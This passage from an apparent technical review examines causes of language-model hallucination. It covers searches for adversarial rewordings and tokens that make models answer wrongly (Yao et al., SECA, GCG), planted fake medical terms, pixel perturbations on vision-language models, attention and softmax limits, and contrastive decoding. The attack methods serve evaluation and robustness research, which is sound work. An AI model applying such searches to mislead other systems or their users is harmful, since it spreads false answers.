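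The word substitutions often damaged the question. Yao and colleagues limited how many tokens were replaced but did not check whether the question kept its meaning, and in one about the start of the Second World War, "when" became "where". Some of the new tokens were hints. The altered question about Apple contained the name "Barry", and one about the sixteenth American president contained part of the name "Napoleon", which was the answer Vicuna then gave. The prompts that started as random tokens did not stay random, and the one for the 2020 American election ended up with several words about elections.

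### Does successful search make hallucinations adversarial?

Yao and colleagues conclude that hallucinations may be another view of adversarial examples and a fundamental characteristic of language models. They support this with a theorem about attention. An attention block's output at position $i$ is a weighted average of value vectors,

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V e_j, \qquad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1$$

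where $e_j$ is the input vector at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $W_V$ is a fixed matrix. If an attacker replaces every input vector with the vector $e_t$ of some desired token, the weights no longer matter and the output is $W_V e_t$. The theorem is correct, but the "perturbation" in its proof overwrites the whole input with copies of the desired token. It shows only that the output depends on the input, which is true of any useful model.

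In a related experiment, Yao and colleagues adjusted the input vectors freely and got Vicuna to output 99.86% of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Those tokens can form true answers as well as false ones. A search this powerful could presumably also find gibberish that makes the model name Steve Jobs as a founder of Apple, but that would not explain why models get facts right.

The conclusion therefore does not follow from the fact that search can find prompts that cause hallucinations. Models also invent birthdays when nobody has searched for a prompt that makes them do so. It would be evidence for a common cause if training a model to resist attacks also reduced its errors on ordinary questions, or if both kinds of error depended on the same internal features. Yao and colleagues did not test either possibility.

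One of their results suggests that attacked prompts differ measurably from normal ones. They computed the entropy of the distribution for the first token of the reply, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. The entropy was usually low for the original questions and higher for the attacked prompts. Refusing to answer whenever it exceeded 1.6 blocked 61.5% of the altered questions and 46.1% of the prompts built from random tokens, without blocking any of the originals. The filter may become less effective if attackers learn about it, because they could search for prompts that also keep the entropy low.

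### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, restricted the search much more strictly, to fluent rewordings with the same meaning and the same right answer. For example, a question asking for $p$ in 24 = 2$p$ might be reworded to ask which number gives 24 when doubled.

They started from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and kept 347 questions on 16 subjects for which every model they planned to attack gave the right letter the highest probability. For each question $x_0$, the search looks for a rewording $x$ that maximises the probability of a wrong letter $y^*$:

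$$\max_x\; \log P(y^* \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{SE}(x, x_0) = 1$$

The target $y^*$ is the wrong letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. $\mathrm{SE}$ equals 1 if the checker, GPT-4.1-Mini, classifies the two questions as equivalent. Among other things, each question must imply the other, and the new one must not add information or omit anything essential.

In each round, a smaller model, GPT-4.1-Nano, rewords each of the three best questions found so far in three ways. The search keeps the rewordings that make the wrong letter more probable than the current best question does, and the checker removes any that change the meaning. The search runs for up to 30 rounds. The method needs the probabilities of the answer letters but no gradients, so it also works on some commercial models.

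Liang and colleagues then sampled answers at a temperature of 1. An attempt succeeded if the model chose a wrong letter and another model, GPT-4.1, found a factual or faithfulness error in the explanation. For the main comparison, they used 218 questions to save computing time and counted a question as broken if at least one of 30 attempts succeeded.

| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions | Token search (GCG) |
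|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.20% | 80.29% | 6.26% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.52% | 81.24% | 9.86% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.19% | 36.86% | 0.57% |

GCG, a well-known token-by-token search, did worse than no attack. It starts by adding meaningless text to the question, which made the wrong letter less probable, and 300 steps of search did not restore the lost probability. Nearly all of its final prompts also failed the meaning check.

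### What thirty tries measure

The rate of 48.20% for unaltered questions looks odd, since Llama-3-3B ranked the right letter first on all of them. It arises because the measure counts a question as broken after a single failure. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each attempt, it fails at least once in 30 attempts with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^{30}$$

A failure rate of just 2.2% per attempt would give about 49%. The next table averages the published rates over the 16 subjects.

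| Model | Original, one try | Reworded, one try | Original, 30 tries | Reworded, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 4% | 23% | 47% | 81% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | under 1% | 17% | 7% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | under 1% | 18% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | under 1% | 25% | 5% | 35% |

The single-try columns are closer to what a user would experience, and they suggest two kinds of error. Llama's failures on the original questions are mostly selection errors, in which the right letter was the most probable but random sampling occasionally picked another. GPT-4.1-Nano's failures on the reworded questions are mostly model errors. It failed on 25% of them on the first try and on only 35% after 30 tries, so the new wording seems to have made the wrong letter the likely choice on most of the questions it failed. The model knew enough to answer the original questions, so these errors resemble the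 mistakes about scientists whose decisive facts the models knew.

The reworded questions were generally longer than the originals and used more varied vocabulary. Liang and colleagues suggest that this obscures the question's meaning. The search did not isolate the effects of length and vocabulary, so their link to hallucination is only a correlation.

### How far to trust the meaning check

SECA's published error rate on the meaning check is zero, but the method guarantees this because the same checker had already removed every rewording it marked as faulty. A more informative comparison is with two human annotators, who agreed with the checker on 86.5% and 80.8% of the pairs they examined. The checker accepted every pair that the annotators considered equivalent, but the annotators rejected 23% and 32% of the pairs it accepted.

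The search probably makes this worse. It tries many rewordings and keeps the ones most likely to produce a wrong answer, and questions whose meaning has shifted slightly are likely to be among them. In one published chain of rewordings, a question about the "wild progenitor" of maize eventually becomes one about a "historical plant", which omits that the plant was wild.

If a third of the successful rewordings for Qwen-2.5-7B were invalid, its rate would fall from 36.86% to about 25%, which is still more than twice the rate for the original questions. The effect is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. The experiments also cover only multiple-choice questions and models that answer without long reasoning first.

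### Rewordings that turn models away from a document

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) applied the same idea to faithfulness errors in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*. They gave models a document containing the answer and reworded only the question. The documents came from collections of company filings, passages on general topics, and passages that deliberately contradict common knowledge. All models used greedy decoding, so random sampling could not cause the errors.

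Probabilities were not available for commercial models, so another model scored each reply for signs of unfaithfulness, and the search kept the rewordings whose replies scored worst. The table shows how often rewordings that passed a meaning check turned a faithful answer into an unfaithful one.

| Model | Company filings | General topics | Contradictory passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.0% | 14.0% | 46.7% |
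| GPT-5 nano | 25.0% | 22.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.0% | 24.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 chat | 16.3% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 57.1% |

The samples were small. Sharma and colleagues say they used 100 examples per collection, but every accuracy they report for these models is a multiple of 2%, which is what 50 examples would produce.

The contradictory passages were by far the easiest to attack, which fits the idea that a model's stored knowledge competes with the document. One passage described the facial tumour disease of Tasmanian devils as non-infectious. After the rewording, MiniMax-M2.1 called it a contagious cancer, which is true but contradicts the passage.

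Many of the other failures were not hallucinations in the usual sense. Of the successful attacks in the table, the researchers' classifier labelled 22.7% as abstentions, in which the model refused, hedged or said that the document lacked the information, 28.7% as faulty reasoning, and only 10.7% as unsupported or invented content. A failure could have several labels or none. In one case, GPT-5 nano named three of a bank's five subsidiaries, which is incomplete but not false. When the same method was used on open models, 56.4% of the failures were abstentions, mainly because the search was designed to elicit the phrase "Unable to answer". The attacks show that models use documents unreliably, but their success rates overstate how often rewording makes models invent something.

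Another method left the question intact and added at most three irrelevant tokens. This made between 53% and 64% of Llama 3.1 8B's faithful answers unfaithful, depending on the collection. In one example, a stray capital letter after the question made a smaller Llama model continue as if it were writing a multiple-choice exam, with invented answer options. A person would ignore the letter as a typo, but exams are common in training text, so the letter makes an exam a plausible continuation.

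Sharma and colleagues also tested how much the meaning check matters for GCG, a token-by-token search. With a loose limit on similarity, GCG appeared to succeed on 92% to 100% of questions for two small models, but the stricter check rejected at least 85% of the questions because their meaning had changed. Yao and colleagues did not use such a check, which may also explain their high success rates.

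### An invented detail in a patient's notes

A falsehood in the input can also mislead a model without any search. Mahmud Omar and a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, wrote 300 fictional medical cases, each containing one invented term. Examples in HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* include a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Six chatbots accepted or elaborated on the invented terms in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model.

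The researchers then added one line to the prompt, warning that some of the information might be inaccurate. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, this cut the errors nearly in half. GPT-4o's error rate fell from 53% to 23% (Medical Economics, 2025). Setting the temperature to zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, did not significantly improve the results. The errors therefore came mainly from the probabilities the models assigned to tokens, not from random sampling.

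The effect of the warning suggests that the models could often have identified the term as doubtful but did not do so without it. However, a model that flagged every term as doubtful would also do well on this test. Real but rare terms would again be a useful control for measuring how often the warning leads a model to flag a genuine term.

The cases mainly test whether a model accepts a false premise, although the team described its work as a test of adversarial hallucination. The researchers planted the terms on purpose but did not select the most damaging ones by trying many on a model, so the inputs are adversarial only in the looser sense. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, classes the test as an adversarial prompt that does not imitate real clinical use. That criticism is fair for the wording of the cases, but a misheard dictation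 or a copying error could put a meaningless term into real notes.

The models in this test are now old. In a later study, from 2026, Omar and colleagues examined how 20 models respond to false medical claims in hospital notes, social media posts and simulated cases. Larger models tended to accept fewer of the false claims, with exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a report on the study.

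### Searching the pixels for an absent object

Attackers can also target a vision-language model through its image. Suppose an attacker wants the model to report a dog in a photograph $x$ of an empty beach. If $q$ is the question "What is in this picture?" and $y^*$ is a sentence that mentions a dog, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta} \log P(y^* \mid x + \delta,\, q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

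The attacker backpropagates through the language model and the image encoder to find how each pixel affects the probability of the sentence, then changes the pixels by projected gradient descent, as with an image classifier. Another approach does not use the sentence, and instead changes the beach image so that the encoder's output moves towards its output for a photograph of a dog. The language model then receives vectors that resemble those of a dog, so it may describe one even if it uses the image as intended.

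If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, no judge has to decide whether the altered photograph still shows an empty beach. This avoids the main weakness of the text experiments. A fair test still needs to include random changes of the same size, to check whether the direction of the change matters, and the unaltered image, to measure how often the model invents objects anyway.

The second comparison matters because the error rate without an attack can already be very high. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* evaluated several general-purpose models on unaltered X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. In 74.4% of 2,520 readings, the model reported a finding that was not in the image. Supplying information about the patient lowered the rate from 81.4% to 67.4%. Even the best model, Gemini 2.0, had a rate of 51.7%. An attack that produced false findings in 80% of such images would have raised the rate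 only slightly.

### False structures in reconstructed scans

Some medical images are themselves the output of a model. An MRI scanner records measurements from which a computer calculates the image, and taking fewer measurements makes the scan faster. If $x$ is the true image and $A$ is the matrix that describes the scanner, the measurements are $y = Ax$ plus noise. When there are fewer measurements than pixels, many images fit the same data, and a neural network can choose among them using what it learned from earlier scans.

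Tiny disturbances can then create or remove whole structures. Let $x$ be an image of healthy tissue and $x'$ the same image with a small lesion. Suppose that a reconstruction method $\Psi$ recovers both from noiseless measurements with an error of at most $\eta$. By the triangle inequality, its two outputs must differ by at least $\|x' - x\| - 2\eta$, while the measurements differ only by $\|A(x' - x)\|$. The method must therefore magnify some change in the measurements by a factor of at least

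$$L \ge \frac{\|x' - x\| - 2\eta}{\|A(x' - x)\|}$$

If the lesion has size 1 and changes the measurements by only 0.01, and the method's error is at most 0.1, then the factor is at least (1 − 0.2)/0.01 = 80. A disturbance of size 0.01 in the healthy patient's measurements produces an image with a lesion if it happens to match the change the lesion would make. Subtracting the same disturbance from the other patient's measurements hides that patient's lesion.

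A more stable method must be less accurate. If it magnifies changes by no more than a factor of 5, then $\eta$ must be at least 0.475 by the inequality, so the method must badly distort at least one of the two images, for example by blurring the lesion away. If the lesion does not affect the measurements, both patients produce identical data, and any method will draw the lesion for both or for neither.

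This argument applies to every method that restores detail the measurements barely contain, whether or not it uses a neural network. A network can learn from training which structures are common, but not whether this patient has one. Similarly, a language model asked for a birthday missing from its corpus has learned what birthdays look like but has to guess the date. More measurements of the right kind would help, because they make $\|A(x'-x)\|$ larger.

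The bound describes a disturbance in the worst direction, while ordinary scanner noise points in random directions. With 10,000 measurements, random noise of total size 0.01 typically has a component of only about 0.0001 along any one direction. A false lesion caused by noise along the worst direction alone would be too faint to notice. But a scanner may have many such weak directions, and their effects can add up, so the practical risk depends on their number and the strength of the noise.

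### From the worst case to ordinary use

Searches for harmful rewordings have the same gap between the worst case and the typical one. With three questions in play, three rewordings of each and 30 rounds, SECA can examine up to 270 rewordings of a question. If only 1% of acceptable rewordings made a model fail, 270 independent draws would include at least one of them with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{270} \approx 0.93$$

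The real draws are not independent, because each round builds on the most damaging questions so far, which should make success even easier. The success rate can therefore be high even if the error rate is low for people who phrase the question in their own way. To estimate that error rate, researchers would have to collect rewordings without looking at the model's answers, then measure how often the model fails across all of them.

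The planted medical terms come closer to such an estimate, because nobody selected them for their effect on a particular model. Their error rate still has to be multiplied by how often such terms occur in practice. If one set of notes in 500 contained a meaningless term and a model accepted 60% of them, this cause would affect about 0.12% of notes, which could still matter in a large hospital.

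## Errors in the probabilities a transformer computes

Models sometimes give wrong answers even when the prompt is familiar, is not adversarial and contains all the necessary facts. One proposed cause is a fault in the decoder, the part of the network that turns the input into a next-token distribution. Engineers also use "decoder" for the procedure that picks tokens. Faults in the network produce model errors, which a better way of picking tokens cannot reliably repair. Researchers have looked for such faults in the attention layers and in the final layer, which computes the logits.

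### Attention to the model's own words

A model that summarises an article computes each new token from the article and from the summary so far. If its attention goes mostly to the summary, the next words may follow smoothly from the last ones without any support in the article. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measure this with a "lookback ratio". For each attention head, let $A_{\text{source}}$ be the average attention weight on a token of the input and $A_{\text{new}}$ the average weight on a token the model has already written. Then

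$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{source}}}{A_{\text{source}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to an article of 1,000 tokens and 40% to the 50 tokens of summary written so far. The average attention per token is 0.0006 for the article and 0.008 for the summary, so the ratio of the article's average to the sum of the two averages is about 0.07. If the summary had 200 tokens and the split stayed the same, the ratio would be about 0.23. The ratio therefore depends on the length of the texts as well as on where the attention goes.

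Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the passages that the source did not support, and labelled only half of the summaries and two thirds of the answers as correct. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to separate supported from unsupported text using the lookback ratios of all 1,024 heads, and compared it with a classifier that used the activations of one late layer. A classifier scores 0.5 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it is perfect.

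| Text and task | Lookback ratios | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Marked passages, same task as in training | 0.89–0.91 | 0.83–0.91 |
| Marked passages, other task | 0.82–0.85 | 0.84–0.85 |
| Eight-token windows, same task | 0.85–0.87 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Eight-token windows, other task | 0.66 | 0.58–0.59 |

The ratios predict faithfulness errors well when somebody has marked where each suspect passage begins and ends. A monitor running during generation doesn't have these marks, so it has to use windows of text instead. On a new kind of task, its predictions would be only moderately better than chance.

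*LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring new models through their attention, restates the finding as a simple rule that a token is more likely to be a hallucination if the model attended mainly to its earlier reply when producing it. The classifier is weaker evidence for this rule than it seems, because it gives each attention head its own positive or negative weight. It could also score well if, in some heads, more attention to the earlier reply were a sign that a token is not a hallucination.

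The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a model may attend less to a document after failing to find a match for the answer there. Chuang and colleagues used the classifier to change the output by sampling eight continuations at a time and keeping the one with the best score. This reduced the number of summaries with hallucinations from 510 to 414 on a set of 1,000 news articles. But an entailment model, which checks only whether one text follows from another, did equally well without access to attention. The experiment shows that the ratios help to identify better continuations. To show that misplaced attention causes the errors, one would have to redirect the attention without otherwise changing the computation.

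### A memory of one bit

Attention can also fail on a simple task where the right place to attend is always clear. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, trained networks on strings of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the digit that follows it, "ignore" has no effect, and "read" must be followed by the digit most recently written. After "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read", the next digit must be 1.

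The training strings were 512 symbols long, and 80% of their instructions were "ignore". Liu and colleagues tested the networks on strings with 98% "ignore", where the last write can be hundreds of symbols back, and on strings with only 10%, where many writes are close together. Transformers made sporadic errors on both kinds. The error rates differed between training runs with different random seeds, and even between stages of the same run. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory at each symbol, was trained on a twentieth of the data and made no errors in any of 100 runs.

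A small transformer can solve the task perfectly with the right parameters, so the errors come from the parameters that training finds. Penalising diffuse attention during training reduced the errors roughly tenfold, but some of the sharpened heads then put most of their attention on the wrong write. Including the rare kinds of string in the training data was by far the most effective remedy, but even then only 6 of 25 runs ended with no detected errors. The errors therefore come from both unfamiliar patterns in the input and an architecture that handles them badly.

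Language models of around 10 billion parameters could do a version of the task written in ordinary words, but they made occasional errors, which became more frequent in longer texts. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that such glitches account for some faithfulness errors in language models, but they did not test this.

### Attention that spreads too thinly

One reason why attention may miss a distant token is that softmax divides a fixed total of 1 among all the tokens. Suppose a single token is relevant and its attention score is 5.7 higher than that of every other token. Since $e^{5.7}$ is about 299, its weight among $n$ tokens is

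$$\frac{299}{299 + (n-1)}$$

With 10 tokens, the sum in the denominator is 308 and the relevant token gets 97% of the attention. With 10,000 tokens, the sum is 10,298 and the relevant token gets 2.9%, although it still has by far the highest score. The head's output is then mostly an average of irrelevant material.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a transformer with a fixed vocabulary, every head that attends to the whole input must spread its attention once the input is long enough. The highest and lowest scores in such a transformer never differ by more than some bound $\delta$, so no token's weight in an input of $n$ tokens can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$.

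How soon this happens depends on $\delta$. In Gemma 2B, the spread on a 4,000-token file of code averaged 5.7 across heads (the figure used above), but the widest was 14.8. A head with that spread could still give one token 99.6% of its attention among 10,000 tokens and 72% among a million. A model needs only a few such heads to retrieve a fact, so the theorem does not show that models must fail at the input lengths people use.

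In the accompanying experiment, Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, then gave it bigger sets without further training.

| Items in the set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% |

Sharpening the attention by an amount that depended on its spread raised the last figure only to 14.0%. Spreading is therefore part of the problem, but in large sets the head may also give the highest score to the wrong item, which sharpening cannot correct.

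Another remedy is to multiply all the scores by $\log n$. A lead of $g$ then becomes $g \log n$, and the top token's weight becomes $n^g/(n^g + n - 1)$, which stays high as the input grows if $g$ is above 1. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows in a simplified model that this is the right rate of growth. With less scaling, the tokens' vectors all collapse towards one direction, and with more, each token attends only to itself. The result justifies a scaling already used in the Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending a model's context. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero.

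Spreading seems to affect language models when prompts are extremely long. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies it as the reason models fail to pick the right document from very large collections in the prompt. This failure is not necessarily a hallucination, because the model could report that it found nothing.

### The softmax bottleneck

The last layer also limits which probability distributions a transformer can compute. It computes each token's logit as the dot product of a $d$-dimensional activation vector $h$ and that token's output vector $w$. The vocabulary usually has far more than $d$ tokens, so the logits cannot all vary independently. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that if $d$ is too small for the variety of distributions in a language, the model must get at least one of them wrong, whatever its other layers compute.

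*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) illustrates this with four words. In many models the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". If the two steps are identical, then

$$w_{\text{king}} + w_{\text{woman}} = w_{\text{queen}} + w_{\text{man}}$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $h$ gives the same equation for the logits. After softmax it becomes

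$$P(\text{king})\,P(\text{woman}) = P(\text{queen})\,P(\text{man})$$

Suppose a story has two characters, a king and a woman, and the next sentence begins "Through the door came the". A good model would give "king" and "woman" probabilities of about 0.49 each and the other two words about 0.01 each. These probabilities are impossible because the product on the left would be 0.24 and the product on the right 0.0001. If "king" and "woman" are equally likely, at least one of the two wrong words must be at least as likely as they are. Any vocabulary with more than $d + 1$ tokens is subject to at least one equation of this kind, though the equation is usually less tidy and involves many tokens.

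For factual errors, the constraint matters less than this example suggests. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to give the most probable token its correct probability in every context, to any desired precision. Intuitively, the tokens' vectors lie around a circle, and $h$ points at the vector of the most probable token. The paper also cites a result by Ronen Basri and David Jacobs that extends this to distributions over several leading tokens. A token whose vector is surrounded by the others could never be the most probable, but trained models rarely have this problem, as the title of *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) indicates.

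Experiments also suggest that the limit has little effect in large models. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) found that restricting the output layer began to hurt performance only below about 1,000 dimensions, and even Llama 3 8B has 4,096. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, took about 84,000 contexts from the Pythia models' training corpus and counted which tokens followed each one. Logits restricted to 2,560 dimensions, the width of a mid-sized Pythia model, could match these counts far more closely than any actual Pythia model did, including wider ones. The test was lenient, because the fit had to cover only 84,000 contexts, while training involves some 300 billion predictions. Still, the result is evidence that the limit did not cause most of the models' deviation from their corpus.

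Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow output layer harms the model during training. Corrections to the logits must pass back through this layer to reach the rest of the network, and in five families of models they lost 95% to 99% of their magnitude on the way. Godey and Artzi also gave networks the trivial task of repeating one symbol, which the right parameters would solve perfectly. The networks learned it with a small vocabulary but not with one of 131,072 symbols. When they varied only the width of the output layer in a 2-billion-parameter language model, the version with 4,096 dimensions learned 16 times faster than the one with 32. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions helped much less, adding about half a point on average across the benchmarks.

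None of these experiments measured hallucinations. The layer may contribute to them indirectly by slowing learning, which would leave a model with fewer facts and more to guess. But the bottleneck mainly restricts how a model divides probability among several good continuations, so it probably matters less for questions with one right answer, such as a person's birthday.

### Long answers about images

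In a vision-language model, the image tokens share a fixed total of attention with the prompt and the answer, so the image's share can fall as the answer grows, even if no attention score changes. Suppose an image has 196 tokens, the prompt has 50, and every token has the same attention score. The image gets 196/246, or 80%, of the attention at the start of the answer, and 196/746, or 26%, after 500 tokens of the answer.

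Measurements on real models are similar. In *IKOD* (2025), the share of attention on the image fell by 53% to 80% between the beginning and end of answers in seven of the eight models tested. It fell by 26% in the eighth, InstructBLIP, which condenses each image into only 32 vectors. *Persistent Visual Memory* (2026) found that the text eventually receives nearly a hundred times as much attention as the image. The number of tokens alone would not explain such a large ratio in the example above, so the text tokens probably have higher scores as well.

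The output also depends less on the image as the answer gets longer. *CRoPS* (2026) measures how much the next-token distribution changes when the image tokens are removed at each step, and finds that this change shrinks sharply over the course of the answer. According to *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026), the 30% of tokens with the lowest visual attention are hallucinated markedly more often than the rest.

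These findings fit the idea that models shift from describing the picture to continuing the text, but they do not establish it. Descriptions tend to begin with the largest objects and end with small or doubtful details, which would be harder to get right even if attention to the image stayed constant. Later words may also depend less on the image because the answer already contains the relevant facts. If a model has written that a brown dog is asleep on a sofa, it can call the dog peaceful without using the image again.

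An image may influence an answer considerably even when its tokens receive little attention. *ReGround* (2026) cites a finding by Kaduri and colleagues that models attend to the image mostly in their early layers, and that the question tokens then act as a compressed description of it. Later layers can use this description without attending to the image tokens. A convincing test would compare mentions of the same object at the same point in an answer, with and without boosting attention to the image.

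### Subtracting the suspected fault

Contrastive decoding offers another way to test these diagnoses. These methods compute the logits twice, once normally and once in a way that should make the suspected fault worse, then subtract a scaled copy of the second set from the first. If the diagnosis is right, tokens that the fault made more probable should lose more from the subtraction than other tokens.

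DoLa, which a team including Chuang published in 2023, contrasts two layers of the same network. It applies the output layer to the activations of an earlier layer as well as the last one and scores each token $y$ by

$$\log p_{\text{last}}(y) - \log p_{\text{early}}(y)$$

At each step, DoLa contrasts the final layer's distribution with that of the early layer that differs most from it. The method assumes that early layers favor commonplace continuations and later ones add facts. In its original tests, DoLa raised the scores of the first LLaMA models by 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but it does little about errors in which the model is confident.

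Context-aware decoding, also from 2023, runs the model with and without the supplied document $c$. If $x$ is the question and $z$ the logit, the new logit is

$$(1+\alpha)\, z(y \mid c, x) - \alpha\, z(y \mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast. The method targets answers that come from the model's memory instead of the document. Its inventors reported a 14.3% gain in a measure of factuality when LLaMA summarised articles.

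Visual contrastive decoding, or VCD, does the same with a clear image $v$ and a version $v'$ covered in noise:

$$(1+\alpha)\, z(y \mid v, x) - \alpha\, z(y \mid v', x)$$

Suppose the picture shows a purple carrot, and the logits are 2.0 for "purple" and 2.2 for "orange". With the noisy image they are 0.5 and 2.0, because the model relies on the usual colour of carrots. At $\alpha = 1$, the new logits are 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 for "purple" and 2 × 2.2 − 2.0 = 2.4 for "orange", so the correct colour now has the higher logit.

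DoLa and VCD also discard every token whose original probability is below some fraction $\beta$, often 0.1, of the most probable token's, so that the subtraction doesn't promote absurd tokens. This rule turned out to have a larger effect than intended.

### Why the scores rose

Much of the evidence for VCD came from POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in a picture. The right answer is "yes" for half of them. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) compared VCD with greedy decoding on two parts of POPE, using the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023.

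| Question set | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, VCD | "Yes" answers, greedy | "Yes" answers, VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects | 87.1% | 88.6% | 39.2% | 46.4% |
| GQA, misleading objects | 80.9% | 78.0% | 54.0% | 63.3% |

VCD made the model answer "yes" more often in both cases, which helped where the model had said "yes" too rarely and hurt where it had said it too often. This happened because the model mostly answered "no" when given a noisy image, so subtracting the logits from that image favored "yes" whether or not the object was there. Telling a larger LLaVA model to answer "yes" whenever possible raised its accuracy on the first kind of question from 86.7% to 90.2%, slightly more than VCD did.

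The safeguard has a second effect when the model samples its answers at random. In one example, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. The threshold was a tenth of the higher probability, or 9.12%, so the safeguard discarded "yes" and the model always answered "no", as it would under greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain under sampling to this safeguard. Their figures support that for the misleading GQA questions, where the safeguard alone raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3% and VCD reached 76.4%. For GQA questions about randomly chosen objects, the safeguard accounts for only 1.6 points of VCD's 2.8-point gain, and the push towards "yes" may explain some of the rest.

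Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested how well the subtraction in visual contrastive decoding (VCD) separated LLaVA-1.5's wrong "yes" answers from its correct ones. It scored 0.523, barely above chance, and pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes". Adding the same constant to every question's "yes" logit gave better accuracy than VCD or either of two related methods.

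This seems to happen because the noisy image still shows too much of the object. Even in the noisy run, a simple classifier could detect from the model's activations whether the object was there (a score of 0.777), and information present in both runs largely cancels in the subtraction. The model's normal activations also contained information about whether the object was present from the eighth layer onwards, before the wrong answer formed, yet the model still answered "yes".

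Bendre and colleagues then had three models describe 500 photographs and counted the descriptions that mentioned at least one absent object.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the safeguard only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Replacing VCD's adjustment in LLaVA with random numbers of similar size lowered the rate from 57.2% to 51.4%, so the adjustment did worse than random noise.

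These results count against VCD as a remedy, but they don't show that the diagnosis behind it is wrong. Habits of language may well cause models to report absent objects, even if blurring the image is a poor way to isolate those habits. *CRoPS* identifies a further weakness in VCD. Late in an answer, the image has little effect on the output, so the two runs hardly differ just where errors are thought to be most common. The criticism of VCD does not automatically extend to context-aware decoding, which removes the document completely and so leaves none of its contents to cancel, or to DoLa, which neither team tested.

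The table also separates selection errors from errors in the computed probabilities. Switching from random sampling to greedy decoding lowered the error rates by 4 to 8 percentage points, and most of that drop came from removing selection errors. Under greedy decoding, half of LLaVA's descriptions and over a fifth of those from the newer models still mentioned something that was not there.

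## Randomness in choosing the next token

Greedy decoding avoids selection errors, but most chat services sample at random, partly because greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text. Developers control the randomness by sharpening or flattening the next-token distribution and by excluding its least probable tokens.

### Temperature and truncation

Temperature, written $\tau$, divides every logit before softmax:

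$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The table applies this to the three cities that could follow "The capital of Australia is", with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, so a temperature of 0 conventionally means greedy decoding. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, so whether lowering it helps depends on which token ranks first. Here, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of a wrong city from 33% to 13%. If "Sydney" had the logit of 2 and "Canberra" the logit of 1, the same change would cut the chance of the right answer from 24% to 12%, and greedy decoding would reduce it to zero. Raising the temperature to 2 would increase the chance of the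 right answer to only 31%.

Truncation keeps a set $S$ of the most probable tokens, discards the others and rescales what remains:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \in S$$

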